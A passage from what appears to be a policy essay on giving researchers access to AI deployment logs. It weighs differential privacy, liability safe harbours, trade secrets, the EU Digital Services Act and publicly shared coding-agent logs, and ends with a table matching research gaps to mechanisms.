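The first objection concerns privacy. Strauss and colleagues want to protect the event statistics with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included. At one fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1, with each person contributing at most one case), 95% of noisy counts would be within 30 of the true count. That much noise would hardly affect Tang and colleagues' count of 16,118 failures, but it would make the count of the 11 that caused lasting damage useless. Noisy counts also can't show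 which instruction a user's complaint refers to. Researchers need the traces for that, and traces may contain a customer's code, passwords or medical history. Researchers will probably have to do some of this work on secure computers that they can't copy data from.

Liability is a more awkward problem. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep logs private partly because the logs could help someone sue them. A broad safe harbour would encourage sharing, but it could also protect a company from claims by people it had harmed.

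They compare their proposal to the reports that American banks must file about suspicious transactions, with protection from lawsuits if they file in good faith. The aviation system is a better model, because the bank reports mostly concern possible wrongdoing by customers, not the bank's own failures, and the law forbids banks to reveal that a report exists. The aviation system protects the report, but the violation still stands, and accidents are excluded. An AI safe harbour could similarly bar plaintiffs from using the data a company shared, while leaving them free to sue on other evidence.

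Companies would also object, with some justification, that the data contains trade secrets, since the proposed records include training methods. Confidentiality agreements can help, but they shouldn't give a company control over the findings. Strauss and colleagues complain that academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication. An agreement could instead give the company a fixed period to remove secrets, without letting it block a result because it is embarrassing.

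They also argue that sharing would take minimal effort because monitoring tools already store traces in similar formats. This is probably too optimistic, because someone would still have to remove personal information from millions of free-form conversations, which is harder than settling on a common format.

Europe's Digital Services Act already applies a related idea to social media by requiring very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data. After earlier work found shortcomings in the access that platforms provided, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms’ Research API Data Access*, audited the platforms' research feeds by comparing them with what users see. An AI law would need a similar check, because researchers can't tell from a feed alone what a company has left out. The check would also be harder to do, since most conversations with AI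 systems were never public.

### Logs that programmers already share

Researchers can study coding agents without waiting for a law. Tang and colleagues found most of the sessions they studied by searching the code-hosting site GitHub, and no AI company had to hand over data. Other teams can use the same sessions to check the results or ask different questions. Two earlier studies used logs from the same sources.

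The logs are poorly suited to comparing products. The agent's name is missing from 9,114 of the 20,574 sessions (44%). The larger of the two sources doesn't record which model the agent ran on, and in the smaller one 95% of the labelled responses came from Anthropic's Claude models, so Tang and colleagues couldn't compare failure rates between models.

Better logging tools could fix much of this with little effort. They could record the model's version, the agent's permissions and whether the final code passed its tests, and scan for passwords before publishing anything. They should also include a clear request for programmers' permission to use the logs in research, since someone who saves a chat with a project may not expect anyone to study it. A shared collection of these logs wouldn't represent private companies' systems, but researchers could use it to test their methods before asking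 those companies for access.

### Matching the mechanism to the gap

Each mechanism suits a different gap. More data won't help if companies ignore a remedy they already have, and a committee of companies can't fix a failure that nobody knows how to prevent.

| Gap | Mechanism most likely to reduce it | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Topic gap: few researchers study a failure that practitioners meet | Users, deployers and developers rank failures by harm, and a funder commits money to serious ones that lack a good remedy | Researchers start studies they hadn't already planned, and failures just above the funding cut-off attract more new studies than those just below it |
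| Evidence gap: researchers study the failure only in benchmarks or model internals | Researchers get legally protected access to deployment logs, and use volunteered logs in the meantime | The share of safety papers that draw on deployed systems rises well above 0.8%, and outside teams can reproduce companies' failure rates |
| Uptake gap: a remedy exists but deployers don't use it | Companies that can change the product agree on a remedy, an owner and a deadline, preferably by changing a default setting | The failure becomes rarer per relevant session where companies have adopted the remedy, but not where they haven't |
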